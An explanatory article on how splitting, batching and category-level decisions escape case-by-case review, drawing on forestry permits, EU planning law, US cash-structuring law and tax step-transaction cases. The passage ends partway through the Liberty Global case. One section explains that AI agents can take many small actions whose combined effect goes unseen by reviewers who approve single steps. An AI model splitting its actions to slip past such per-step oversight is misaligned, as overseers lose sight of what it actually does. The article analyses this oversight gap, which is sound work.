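# Avoiding case-by-case oversight by splitting or batching decisions

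## What case-by-case oversight is and how splitting or batching avoids it

Case-by-case oversight means reviewing decisions one at a time. For example, a US bank files a report when a customer pays in more than $10,000 in cash, an insurance company's doctor reviews a single claim, or a user approves a command before an AI agent (a program that acts on its own to complete a task) runs it. Each review depends on a *per-case rule*, which applies to each decision separately, such as a threshold, a required review or a right of appeal. Whoever writes the rule must also define its *unit of review*, which is what counts as one decision, such as a transaction, a claim, a person, a post or a command.

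Per-case rules are weak against the *combined effect*, the total result of many decisions. A person, company or AI agent can follow such a rule every time and still produce the outcome it is meant to prevent.

Suppose a town council reviews any permit to fell more than 10 trees. The councillors care about how many trees the town keeps, but they consider each permit separately, so ten permits for 10 trees each would get no review. The council would review a single permit for the same 100 trees, and might refuse it.

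### Why legislators write rules for single cases

The council could instead have written a rule about the town's tree cover, but it had decent reasons not to. An official can count the trees in one application, but nobody can tell from it what the town will look like in ten years.

*Aggregation and Law* (Porat and Posner, 2012) explains much of the law's structure by this kind of saving. Courts divide wrongdoing into separate claims, each with its own threshold, because separate tests are easier to apply and obey. But this requires judges to ignore relevant information. Suppose a seller makes misleading remarks that fall just short of fraud, and later breaks the contract in a way that falls just short of a serious breach. A court will usually test each act alone, find each insufficient and hold the buyer to the contract, even if the two acts together would justify cancelling it. Courts treat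 doubtful facts the same way. A plaintiff with two independent claims, each 40% likely to be valid, normally loses both, although the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%.

People also want to know in advance what they may do. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. "No more than 10 trees without review" is a rule, and "no unreasonable loss of trees" is a standard. Under a standard, people can guess wrong and then have to adjust. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* weighs this drawback against the better-fitted requirements a regulator can set after watching what people do. A landowner who fells eight trees and then learns that six was the reasonable number cannot put two back. Rules, however, fit badly near their limits, so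 the 10-tree rule requires review for felling eleven dying saplings but not for felling ten ancient oaks.

A decision about one case also gives the person affected something definite to contest, while a total can hide a wrong done to an individual. *Framing Transactions in Constitutional Law* (Levinson, 2002) discusses *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 employment case. An employer used a promotion test with a racially disparate impact, then offset it with an affirmative action programme, so that Black candidates ended up with a higher promotion rate than white ones. The employer cited this "bottom line" as a defence, but the US Supreme Court rejected it, 5–4, and let the plaintiffs challenge the test by itself. The case is a caution against replacing individual review with a check on totals, because the totals there looked fine.

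### Splitting, batching and category-level decisions

*Splitting* is dividing one decision into parts that each fall outside the rule. Let E be the whole effect, T the threshold above which review begins, and e₁, e₂, … eₙ the parts that add up to E. The whole effect goes unreviewed when every part is at or below T, however large E is. The smallest number of parts needed is E divided by T, rounded up. For example, if the threshold is 10 trees, a decision about 100 trees can be split into ten permits.

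Lowering the threshold therefore does not by itself prevent splitting. With T at 5, the same hundred trees need twenty permits, and the council still reviews none of them. In practice, the expense and delay of each additional part limit splitting. Most landowners will not bother to split if every permit requires a fee and a week's wait, but if permits are free and instant, anyone who wants to avoid review can easily do so.

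*Batching* is formally deciding many cases in one act without examining any of them. Here the landowners apply honestly for 30 or 40 trees apiece and the applications go to review, but an official signs the whole stack unread. An insurance doctor also batches when he signs off a group of claim denials without opening the files. Batching is harder to spot on paper than splitting, since every permit's file contains the required application, date and signature. Only evidence from outside the file, such as how long the official spent on it, can show that the application wasn't examined.

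A *category-level decision* is a general setting or policy that changes the outcome of many cases without deciding any of them individually. For example, if a town council redefines "protected tree" to exclude most of the town's trees, nobody needs a permit to fell those trees, so there is no application to examine and no permit decision to appeal. This is often proper, because setting general policy is a council's job, and a public vote on a definition may get more scrutiny than any permit did. The danger arises when notice, reasons and appeal are required for individual cases but the policy has no comparable safeguards.

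### What real felling and planting rules add together

Actual forestry law partly deals with splitting. In England, according to the official guidance *When a felling licence is needed*, an owner may fell up to 5 cubic metres of timber in a calendar quarter without a licence, and may sell no more than 2 cubic metres of that. Section 9 of the Forestry Act, *Requirement of licence for felling* (1967), applies the limit to the "aggregate cubic content" of the trees that one person fells in a quarter, so trees felled on different days count together. This is an *aggregation rule*, which sets out which decisions officials must add together and treat as one. The quarter is its *window*, the period over which they add.

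The count starts again on a fixed date each quarter, so an owner can fell 20 cubic metres over a year. Felling 5 cubic metres on 31 March and another 5 on 1 April counts towards two different quarters. Under the Forestry Commission's *Tree felling* guidance, a property some distance from the owner's other land may have its own allowance, and the local woodland officer can confirm whether it does.

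Ireland had a more careful aggregation rule for planting new forest, but it still allowed splitting between developers. A European directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before giving consent, and allowed them to set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland required an assessment only when new planting exceeded 70 hectares, counting any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years. The European Commission took Ireland to court, arguing among other things that several developers could together cover an entire conservation area while each stayed under 70 hectares. The European Court of Justice accepted that argument in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), finding that Ireland had set thresholds for planting, land reclamation and peat extraction without making sure that developers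 could not defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects.

Some of the evidence came from the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare. A survey there had found 59 new land reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over 4 hectares each, against a threshold of 100 hectares. Ireland argued that this was a trivial share of the Burren's roughly 30,000 hectares and that the Commission had never shown anyone abusing the thresholds. The European Court of Justice held that the clearances, taken together, were likely to have significant effects, and that the Commission did not have to prove abuse because the defect lay in the wording of the legislation. Ireland later lowered its thresholds for afforestation and peat extraction, according to the legal summary on Land Portal, a land governance website.

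The ruling on proof seems right, and it is useful well beyond forestry. Regulators can read a rule to see whether it allows a harmful total, without knowing whether anybody set out to exploit it.

### Efficiency, planning and evasion

Suppose the council's clerk notices ten permits for 10 trees each, all from one landowner. There are at least three explanations. The landowner may have a small crew that can only manage 10 trees at a time, and would have worked in batches for efficiency under any rule. Or the landowner may know the threshold and lawfully plan each season's felling to stay under it. Governments sometimes encourage this kind of planning. For example, the British guidance *Christmas trees and forestry regulations* allows growers to combine several exemptions to fell more trees without a licence. Or the landowner may have decided to clear all hundred trees, expected a refusal,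 and deliberately evaded review by splitting the plan into ten so that the council would never consider the whole.

The ten permits look the same in all three stories. To tell the stories apart, the clerk needs facts that are not on the permits, above all whether there was one plan from the start and whether each part makes sense without the others. English courts ask something similar about building projects, where splitting is colloquially called "salami-slicing". According to Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one*, they treat developments as one project if these are in reality integral parts of an inevitably larger one. In a case summarised in IEMA's *Case law when two developments constitute a single project*, the Court of Appeal let a planning authority treat a relief road and a housing development as two projects because they were sufficiently independent, even though they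 were connected. People also split projects for reasons other than avoiding oversight. *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez de Salamanca, 2016), a study centred on Spain, found that splitting is much more common than people generally accept and happens for various reasons.

A large number of parts, then, proves little about intent. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Odum (1982) pointed out in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* that nobody had decided to destroy it. Hundreds of small tracts were lost one after another, though the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if anyone had asked. Odum took the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose example was the town of Ithaca, New York. Most residents wanted to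 keep their passenger trains, but they lost them by travelling, one trip at a time, by car, bus and plane. The marshes needed protection whether or not anyone was to blame, but punishing someone for their loss would have required a good deal more evidence.

Adopting a general policy also doesn't prove that the council is avoiding oversight. The council might redefine "protected tree" because a beetle is spreading through one species and permit delays are helping it spread. A published definition also treats neighbours alike, which a hundred separate judgements may not do. Suspicion would require further evidence, such as that the council changed the definition a week after refusing a developer's application and that the change mainly affected the developer's trees.

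### Why AI agents make the problem harder

Splitting a decision takes work for each part, which limits how far people can split it, but AI agents reduce that work to almost nothing. An agent can take thousands of small actions in the time a landowner needs to fill in one form. Because software tasks consist of many small steps, those actions may have a large combined effect even when the agent has no intention of avoiding oversight. Whoever deploys the agent can also alter every later action at once by changing one setting, such as a permission or a standing instruction. A reviewer who sees only individual actions may never see that category-level decision.

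Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is hard to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and they argue for continuing visibility into what agents do instead of one-off reports. Reviewers also approve individual steps, but the harm may lie in the outcome. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a record of approvals might contain forty-seven "green lights" and no sign of where they lead. Huang also points out that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying the level at which it must operate.

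A partial compensation is that software can log its actions in a form that another program can total, which no one could do for marshland in 1950. This helps only if somebody holds all the logs. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which the firms that build the model, the system around it and the tools it uses each have part of the information.

### What to add together, over what period and for whom

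Anyone who wants to oversee combined effects has to decide which effects to add together, over what period and for whom. Levinson sorts these choices similarly, by time, scope and groups of people, and shows that they often determine the result before anyone argues the merits. If an employer disadvantages a woman on Monday because of her sex and favours her equally on Friday, a court that looks at a single day will find discrimination, but one that looks at the whole week might not. Levinson advises starting with the law's purpose and deciding what to add together on that basis.

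How the council should add up felling depends on its aim. If it wants to preserve tree cover, it should count all felling in an area over many years, whoever owns the land. It will then sometimes refuse a small permit to an owner who has done nothing wrong, because the neighbours have already felled too many trees. If it wants to catch developers who disguise a large clearance, it should count by owner and by plan, though it will then miss a street where twenty households each fell five trees. The Irish planting rule counted by applicant, which suits the second aim, but the directive it was meant to implement had the first aim.

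Choosing the period over which to count is just as difficult. One of the Commission's examples against Ireland was a peat extraction scheme at Clonfinane Bog that began in 1994 below the 50-hectare threshold. By the time anyone asked, in 1996, whether it needed an assessment, it had already passed 50 hectares. A long period would count such growth, but a reviewer still has to check the total before the peat has been extracted.

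Adding more together is not always better, either. Porat and Posner favour it mainly where it is easy to do, and they take seriously the objection that unlike things have no common scale. There is no obvious way, for example, to add ten felled oaks to a drained pond. American courts have also defined projects narrowly. In 2025 the US Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway meant to serve an oil-producing basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the environmental review for neglecting the extra drilling and refining that the railway might bring. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–0, as the law firm Spencer Fane's *The National Environmental Policy Act's Scope Is Limited* recounts. This ruling does not flatly conflict with the Irish one, because the Irish case concerned many similar projects side by side, while the railway case concerned a project that might cause different projects to expand.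 Both rulings, however, depended heavily on what the court counted as one project.

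## Cash deposits kept below the reporting threshold

American law on cash leaves less room for dispute over what counts as one transaction. A bank must report any customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a regulation specifies which transactions the bank must add together. Because a daily limit is easy to stay under, Congress has also made it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid the report, and banks must alert the government to customers who seem to be doing so.

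The Treasury introduced the report, called a *currency transaction report*, in 1972. Casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, currency exchanges and money transmitters, must also file it. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), each report identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone they were acting for. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which keeps them in a database for investigators to search. Filing a report doesn't stop the deposit or accuse the customer of anything. About 60% of the reports filed over ten years involved businesses, often food shops, restaurants or petrol stations.

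### Three responses to splitting

The Treasury added an aggregation rule in 1987, and the current text is *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's US branches count together. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays below the threshold.

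Even if a bank applies this rule perfectly, a customer can deposit $10,000 a day, or $50,000 over a working week, without a report. A longer window would catch more splitting, but also a lot of ordinary trade. If banks added up deposits by the week, they would have to file a report every week on a café that takes $1,500 in cash a day.

Congress dealt with the gap in 1986 by creating the offence of *structuring*, which depends on the customer's purpose. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* forbids anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, or to attempt or assist it. The offence sets no time window and covers transactions with "one or more" institutions, so a prosecutor can combine deposits made at five banks over two months. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or is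 structuring as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Banks supply much of the evidence through *suspicious activity reports*, which Congress authorised in 1992. A bank must file one when a customer's transactions total at least $5,000 and appear designed to avoid a currency transaction report. The minimum for money services businesses is $2,000. Staff can review weeks or months of deposits to decide whether to file.

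Suppose a customer pays in $49,000 in cash between one Monday and the next, using two banks.

| Day | Cash deposits | Currency transaction report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches of Bank A | Yes, for $11,000 |
| Tuesday | $9,000 at Bank A | No |
| Wednesday | $9,000 at Bank A | No |
| Thursday | $9,000 at Bank B | No |
| Saturday | $6,000 at Bank A | Counts towards Monday |
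| Monday | $5,000 at Bank A | Yes, for $11,000 |

The aggregation rule produces two reports covering $22,000, if Bank A realises that the same customer made the deposits. The other $27,000 goes unreported. If the customer had brought the whole $49,000 to Bank A at once, the bank would have reported all of it.

Bank A may still file a suspicious activity report. It has received $40,000 in six deposits, none above $9,000, and an employee or a program that looks for amounts just under the limit might flag them. Bank B has received one ordinary deposit and has no reason to file a report.

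The structuring offence could cover all seven deposits at both banks, but that depends on why the customer split the money, which deposit slips don't show. A restaurant owner who banks each day's takings commits no offence, even if every deposit is $9,000. Someone who had $49,000 in a safe on the first Monday and deposited it in pieces to avoid the reports has committed a crime. Investigators need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as till receipts or a teller who remembers the customer asking about the limit.

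### What the customer has to know

For several years, appeal courts agreed that proof of this purpose was enough for a conviction. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, the first appeal court to disagree ruled in 1993 that defendants could argue they didn't know structuring was illegal.

The question reached the Supreme Court in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who ran up a debt of $160,000 on one evening in October 1988. He had a week to pay, as Pomeroy-Murphy recounts in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a summary of the case for law students. When he returned with $100,000 in cash, an employee told him that the casino had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and he learned that banks had to do the same. He then bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from local banks.

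There was little doubt about Ratzlaf's purpose, but the criminal penalty at the time applied only to a person who "willfully" broke the structuring law. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the government therefore had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *2034. Sample Instruction*, which turns the ruling into directions for a jury, the defendant had to know about both the bank's duty to report and his own duty not to avoid triggering a report.

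The majority thought people might split deposits without any sense of wrongdoing. Justice Ginsburg's opinion gave the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit.

Congress responded eight months later, in September 1994, by giving the structuring section its own criminal penalty, which applies to "whoever violates this section" and omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the customer knew structuring was a crime. They must still prove that the customer meant to evade the reporting requirement, which in practice means showing that the customer knew about it. The change made the offence much easier to prosecute, since few people leave evidence of what they know about criminal statutes. It also left the business owner in Ginsburg's example open to prosecution.

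### Why the government punishes splitting by itself

Structuring is a crime even when the money was legally obtained and the customer owes no tax on it. Officials defend this mainly by pointing to how criminals respond to the reporting requirement. Many told GAO in interviews that it forces criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect, such as splitting deposits. Financial institutions identified more than 900,000 structuring activities in suspicious activity reports in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Investigators opened reports of this kind through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

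Requiring proof of another crime would also be impractical. Currency transaction reports exist partly to help investigators find out where money came from. If structuring were illegal only when the money came from crime, investigators would need to know its source before they could act against someone who had hidden the evidence of it. Tax investigators also use the reports to find shops that understate their cash income, which is usually lawful.

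These arguments support making it an offence to split deposits and having banks report suspected splitting. They are much weaker grounds for confiscating all the money involved.

### Seizures of lawfully earned money

The government can take structured deposits through *civil forfeiture*, which allows it to seize property connected with an offence without convicting the owner. According to National Law Review, the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a policy from 2012 to 2014 of seizing such deposits even when all the money came from lawful sources.

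The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined a sample of these investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 investigations, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. They found an illegal source or other illegal activity in 26 of them (9%), and no evidence of either in the other 252. Of those 252 cases, 210 affected businesses that deal in cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations, according to a passage reproduced in Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals*.

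A few of the people with lawful money had broken tax law. In the remaining 231 lawful-money cases, 83% of the total, the government kept $17.3 million, according to the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2017). That averages about $75,000 a case. Across all 649 IRS investigations that led to civil forfeitures in the period, the total was $130.6 million. TIGTA also concluded that investigators had compromised taxpayers' rights in 21 cases, according to the law blog Tax Controversy 360.

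Techdirt's headline used the word "innocent", which goes further than the evidence. The auditors looked for other crimes and found none, but many of these owners may have split their deposits on purpose, which was itself illegal. Even so, the results fit badly with the IRS's own procedures, under which forfeiture was meant to disrupt and dismantle criminal enterprises. Such results should be expected from a search for deposits just under $10,000, because most people who regularly deposit thousands of dollars in cash run lawful businesses. Those businesses will make up most of the matches unless investigators also look for something else.

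The IRS formally ended the policy in late 2014, though TIGTA found lapses in the following fiscal year. Under the new policy, which another TIGTA report describes, the IRS seizes structured money from lawful sources only when exceptional circumstances justify it. Members of Congress wanted a limit that the agency couldn't change by itself, and within days of the 2017 review they reintroduced the RESPECT Act, which would set one (Money Laundering News, 2017).

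Congress enacted such a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime, and the owner can ask for a prompt court hearing. Structuring is still a crime, so a shopkeeper who splits deposits of lawfully earned cash to avoid the report can go to prison.

### How investigators use the reports

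GAO's study raises the question of whether $10,000 is still an unusual amount of cash. The threshold has not changed since 1972. If the Treasury had raised it with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

Financial institutions filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, investigators had opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Several large agencies also download the reports into their own systems. When GAO combined most of these records for 2023, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year.

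Opening a report is an imperfect measure of using it. An investigator can read some of the details on a page of search results without opening anything, or download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. A searchable database, like a telephone directory, can be useful even if most of its entries never come up. GAO surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. From their answers, it estimated that 91% of agencies considered the reports important to investigations or prosecutions.

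The same survey offers some evidence that fewer currency transaction reports would be enough. An estimated 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead. The IRS, one of the few agencies that count the cases that start from currency transaction reports, found about 35 a year between 2020 and 2022.

Many banks told GAO that they struggled with the aggregation rule, which requires them to add up transactions by the person at the counter as well as by the account holder. The person at the counter may not be a customer. For example, a messenger might deposit $4,000 into one shop's account in the morning and $7,000 into another's in the afternoon. Each deposit is below the reporting threshold, but together they total $11,000, so the bank must file a report if it knows that the same person made both.

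A teller taking a morning deposit can't know whether another will follow, so banks differ widely in when they record who is making a cash transaction. Some do it for every transaction, one large bank starts at $500, and three other large banks collect nothing about the person at the counter below $10,000. Since a bank only has to combine transactions that it knows are linked, a bank that asks fewer questions will have fewer to combine. Two banks suggested adding up transactions only by the person who benefits from them, which would be simpler but would miss someone who makes deposits for several other people.

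Combining more transactions can also make a report less useful. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and some officials said very large reports mix unrelated transactions and make the money hard to trace. However, in 2023 investigators opened 52% of the reports that listed more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of those that listed one to five. GAO cautions that this may only be because longer lists of names match more searches. It recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements, and FinCEN agreed.

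### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN issued guidance meant to reduce the work of filing suspicious activity reports (American Banker, *Senate Republicans propose raising SAR threshold to $30K*). FinCEN told banks that deposits at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. A bank has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade currency transaction reporting. This should keep some businesses whose takings happen to fall near the limit from being reported, though cautious banks may still file.

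FinCEN has lowered the threshold for currency transaction reports near the Mexican border. It can order businesses in a particular area to file extra reports for up to 180 days, and can renew the order. FinCEN issued the first such order for money services businesses along the border in March 2025. The order covered 30 ZIP codes and was challenged in federal court, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). Businesses had to report cash transactions of $200 or more until September 2025, when FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs* (2025).

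Another order ran from 7 March to 2 September 2026 and covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. Its replacement, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), took effect the next day and runs until 1 March 2027. It keeps the $1,000 threshold but covers only ZIP codes in New Mexico and Texas, and court injunctions exempt some Texas businesses. FinCEN says the reports will help investigators trace Mexican drug cartels' money.

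The border orders lowered the reporting threshold but not the total above which businesses must combine transactions. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the March order gives the example of a customer who cashes a $950 cheque and exchanges $950 in foreign currency in a single sale. The business doesn't have to file a report, because each transaction is below $1,000 and businesses must combine transactions only when they total more than $10,000. The September order defines the transactions it covers in the same way.

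The two transactions total $1,900, which is also below the $2,000 at which a money services business must report suspicious activity. The business therefore has no duty to report a customer who deliberately splits $1,900 to avoid the border order's $1,000 threshold, although FinCEN encourages businesses to report such attempts voluntarily. The customer is still committing a federal crime, because the structuring statute covers evasion of orders of this kind.

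For the rest of the country, politicians want to raise the threshold. A Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would raise it from $10,000 to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). A House bill contains the same increase (U.S. Congress). In a June 2026 letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) criticised FinCEN for leaving the thresholds out of its proposed rule reform. The letter cited about 21.5 million currency transaction reports filed in 2025, as the law firm Orrick (2026) noted.

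FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that senior Treasury officials might raise the reporting thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering an increase and might also take into account how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). The general threshold was still $10,000 then.

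If the threshold were $30,000, a grocer who deposits $9,000 a day would no longer look like someone trying to stay under it. But the customer in the earlier example could deposit the same $49,000 over the same eight days without triggering a currency transaction report, and Bank A would have less reason to find the deposits odd.

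## Tax plans carried out in several steps

A bank can add a $6,000 cash deposit to a $5,000 one, but the steps of a tax plan, such as creating a company, transferring shares and liquidating, can't be added up in the same way. Courts have to decide whether the steps belong together, and then how to tax the whole arrangement. American judges have done this since at least 1935, and in April 2026 three of them split over it in a case about a $2.4 billion deduction.

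### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. United could have sold them and paid her the proceeds as a dividend, but she was trying to avoid the tax on the dividend, as Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* explains.

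She took a longer route. LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering* gives the dates. On 18 September she had the Averill Corporation formed. On 21 September United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to her. On 24 September Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares, and she sold them immediately. She reported a capital gain, which the law taxed more lightly than a dividend.

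Each step fitted the statute. Shareholders owed no tax on shares they received in a corporate "reorganization", which Congress had defined to include a transfer of assets from one company to another that the first company's shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. Gregory controlled Averill completely, so she could receive its shares tax-free. When Averill dissolved, the law treated her as having exchanged those shares for the Monitor shares, which produced a capital gain.

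In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Gregory owed tax as if her company, United, had paid her a dividend. The Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but asked whether what she did was "the thing which the statute intended". Congress had wanted to help companies rearrange their businesses, but Averill was created only to carry shares from United to Gregory and did no other business. The transfer of shares to Averill on 21 September would have looked like an ordinary reorganisation on its own, and its purpose became clear only when Averill was dissolved three days later.

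The appeal court that first heard the case had compared a statute to a melody, which is more than its notes. Judges still use the comparison. vLex's *Gregory v. Helvering* includes a later tax case in which a dissenting judge complained that the majority had "heard the notes but not the melody".

### Three tests for joining steps

American courts developed the *step transaction doctrine*, under which they tax formally separate steps as one transaction when the steps are parts of a single plan. They use three tests, and meeting one can be enough to combine the steps.

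Suppose Anna wants her nephew Ben to have $57,000. Under American gift tax rules, she can give any number of people $19,000 each in 2026 without reporting it. She gives $19,000 each to Ben and two acquaintances, Carl and Dina. A week later, Carl and Dina pass their money on to Ben. None of the five gifts exceeds the limit. If a court treats them as a single $57,000 gift from Anna to Ben, $38,000 of it is a taxable gift that she should have reported.

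Under the *binding commitment* test, a court joins the steps if Anna had legally committed the others to finishing the plan by the time she took the first step. Carl and Dina signed nothing and could have kept the money, so the test isn't met. This test is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to avoid, because a planner can leave the later steps formally optional. Courts use it mainly when years separate the steps.

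Under the *mutual interdependence* test, a court combines steps that would have been pointless without the others. Anna barely knows Carl and Dina and had no reason to give them $19,000 except to get it to Ben, so the test is met. It might not be met if Carl were her brother and she gave him $19,000 every Christmas, because that gift would make sense by itself. English courts apply a similar test to building projects.

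The *end result* test is the broadest. Under it, a court treats the steps as one if Anna planned from the start that Ben would receive all the money. An email to Carl and Dina before the first payment would be good evidence of such a plan. The test could also cover the brother's gift, if he and Anna had agreed that he would pass the money on. Like the offence of splitting cash deposits, the test depends on purpose.

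None of these tests has a fixed time window. A bank adds up one business day's cash, but a court can combine steps taken months apart. A short interval does make a single plan easier to prove. Courts are more reluctant to invent steps that nobody took. They can combine Anna's gifts, but they usually won't tax her as if she had chosen a different transaction.

### The economic substance test

The other main American doctrine lets a court disregard a transaction that does nothing except save tax. It is an *anti-avoidance rule*, which sets aside the form of an arrangement when its purpose or substance defeats the law. Judges developed it from *Gregory* and similar cases, and Congress put it into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o).

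The section applies to any transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is "relevant". Such a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of two conditions:

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax; and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

Some courts had previously accepted either condition. Congress also restricted the common defence that the taxpayer hoped to make a profit. An expected profit now helps only if its present value, after fees, is substantial compared with that of the expected tax saving. A taxpayer who expects to earn $20,000 from a scheme that saves $2 million in tax is unlikely to succeed with this defence.

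Section 7701(o) defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions, but it has no test for when several steps make a series. It also doesn't define "relevant", and only requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. Much of the argument since 2010 has been about the words "transaction" and "relevant".

A taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance normally owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not adequately disclose the transaction. Acting in good faith on professional advice is not a defence.

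### How Project Soy worked

Liberty Global, Inc. was the American part of a telecommunications group with a British parent. It owned 56.6% of Telenet Group Holding, a Belgian company, through a British subsidiary. In 2018 it prepared to sell this stake to its parent without paying American tax on the $2.4 billion gain. The federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit describes the plan in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026).

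The plan relied on a mismatch in the tax law Congress passed in 2017. Under one provision, American shareholders paid tax each year on most of their foreign subsidiaries' earnings. Another gave American companies a deduction for dividends from those subsidiaries. Congress meant the deduction to cover only earnings exempt from the yearly tax. However, the yearly tax applied only to a shareholder who still held the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year. A company that sold a few days earlier could escape the tax on that year's earnings and use the same earnings to support a deduction.

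Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* describes the loophole as a gap between the two provisions' effective dates. The opinion instead describes a gap concerning the last day of the year, as did Liberty Global and its advisers, who called it a "last day of year rule/mismatch".

American law treats the gain on selling a foreign subsidiary as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's accumulated earnings. If Telenet Group Holding had enough earnings, the whole $2.4 billion would therefore count as a deductible dividend. Liberty Global called its plan for producing them Project Soy, and its subsidiaries carried it out over four days in December 2018:

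1. Telenet's operating company reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion. This gave its owner, Telenet Group Holding, a claim on it for money.
2. The holding company bought a financing company from the operating company for $4. The financing company had made loans to the operating company, and those loans now belonged to the holding company for American tax purposes.
3. The operating company replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and preferred shares, then changed its legal form. American tax law had treated it as part of the holding company, so debts between them had not counted. It now became a separate company, and the law treated the holding company as having exchanged the business for shares and debt, at a gain of $4.6 billion.
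4. Liberty Global's British subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the group's British parent for a note worth $3.2 billion. It did so on 28 December, three days before the end of the holding company's tax year.

The first three steps created about $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes, twice as much as the company needed to cover its gain.

Liberty Global knew that the Treasury might close the loophole. Advisers had told its executives that a regulation issued by 30 June 2019 could apply to all of 2018, and the Treasury issued one in time. The company followed the regulation in its first return, reporting almost $2 billion of the new earnings as taxable and deducting about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return that treated the regulation as invalid and deducted the full $2.4 billion. It then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million before the IRS had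 finished examining the return.

In 2022, a federal district court in Colorado sided with Liberty Global and found the regulation invalid because the Treasury had not let the public comment on it beforehand. The government then relied on economic substance. Unusually, the company admitted that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial purpose apart from tax. A transaction must do both to pass the test in section 7701(o), so the company could win only if the test did not apply.

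### Whether the plan was one transaction or four

Liberty Global argued that its steps were exempt because they were "basic business transactions", a phrase from a congressional committee's report on the 2010 law. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* reproduces the relevant passage, which lists choices that courts have long respected even when people make them for tax reasons, such as raising money through debt or shares, or organising a corporation. But according to the same passage, a transaction's compliance with the code does not settle whether the larger series it belongs to has economic substance.

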